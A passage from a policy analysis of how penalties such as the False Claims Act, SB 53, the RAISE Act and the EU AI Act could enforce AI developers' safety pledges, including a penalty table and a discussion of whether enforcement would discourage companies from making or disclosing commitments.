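Governments can do the same with larger contracts. Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. If a developer falsely certified that it had tested a system, and the system was worthless to the government as a result, a $200 million contract could lead to $600 million in damages. The government's actual loss would often be much smaller than the contract, however. An employee who brings the case can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers,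 which makes detection more likely.

Contracts protect the people who sign them. A bank may insist on reliable service but care little whether the developer tests its models for biological weapons risks, since the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm from an attack. It can also waive a clause in return for a lower price, and the public may never know the clause existed. A government buyer is better placed to insist on safety for everyone, but it may also want a supplier to relax its restrictions.

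The table applies the 20% chance of detection to the main routes. The European and contract rows use the $20 billion company and the $200 million contract from the examples above.

| Route | Position in December 2026 | Penalty in the example | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order on deception | Investigation under way | $19 million for one violation lasting a year | $3.9 million |
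| SB 53 | In force | $1 million for one violation | $200,000 |
| RAISE Act | Due to start in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $200,000, then $600,000 |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August | $600 million | $120 million |
| OpenAI restructuring conditions | In force | None stated | Depends on the court |
| False Claims Act | Applies to federal contracts | $600 million | $120 million |

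The FTC and state penalties would rise if a court counted many violations. Even so, a single fine under SB 53 would hardly affect a decision about a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The law's publicity and reporting duties probably influence such decisions more.

### Would penalties lead companies to promise less?

The main objection to enforcing pledges is that companies would then make fewer or weaker ones. A lawyer reading California's complaint could reasonably advise a developer to stop describing its safeguards, because the state is using OpenAI's assurances against the company. A company that had said nothing about its oversight of tests would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone about it.

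The threat of a large fine might discourage companies from admitting lapses. This is a serious concern because much of what outsiders know about AI safety comes from voluntary publications. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers when it could have kept quiet.

The number of promises matters less than the number companies keep. Suppose that without a penalty, ten developers would promise outside testing and four would do it. With a penalty, perhaps only six would promise but five would do it. That would mean four fewer promises but one more developer whose models had outside tests. If only three developers promised, the penalty would have made things worse even if all three kept their word. Nobody has measured which outcome is more likely for AI pledges.

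Some of the lost promises would also have misled customers or legislators, who may see less need for other precautions if they believe an empty pledge. Leaving pledges unenforced does not preserve them either, since companies have weakened pledges without any threat of a fine, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Legislators can limit the problem by requiring a minimum from every company. SB 53 does this only partly, because a company must publish a framework but largely decides how demanding to make it. The EU's approach is stronger because the duties in the act still apply to companies that refuse to sign the code. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI similarly depends on the danger OpenAI's tests created, so the company could not have avoided the claim by saying less.

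A law can also make binding promises more attractive, as British takeover rules did for SoftBank. An AI developer might choose to be bound if customers or governments rewarded it for doing so, or if its competitors were bound too. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 suggests that companies do not always prefer weaker rules, though OpenAI made the request after an attack had already made tougher rules likely.

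To protect voluntary disclosure, an authority could sharply reduce the penalty when a company reports its own breach. If the full penalty is $600 million and the chance of detection is 20%, staying silent has an expected cost of $120 million. A reduced penalty of $110 million would make reporting cheaper than silence and still exceed the $100 million gain from the breach. The company would have to report before an investigation began, and the authority would have to keep its promise of a lower penalty.
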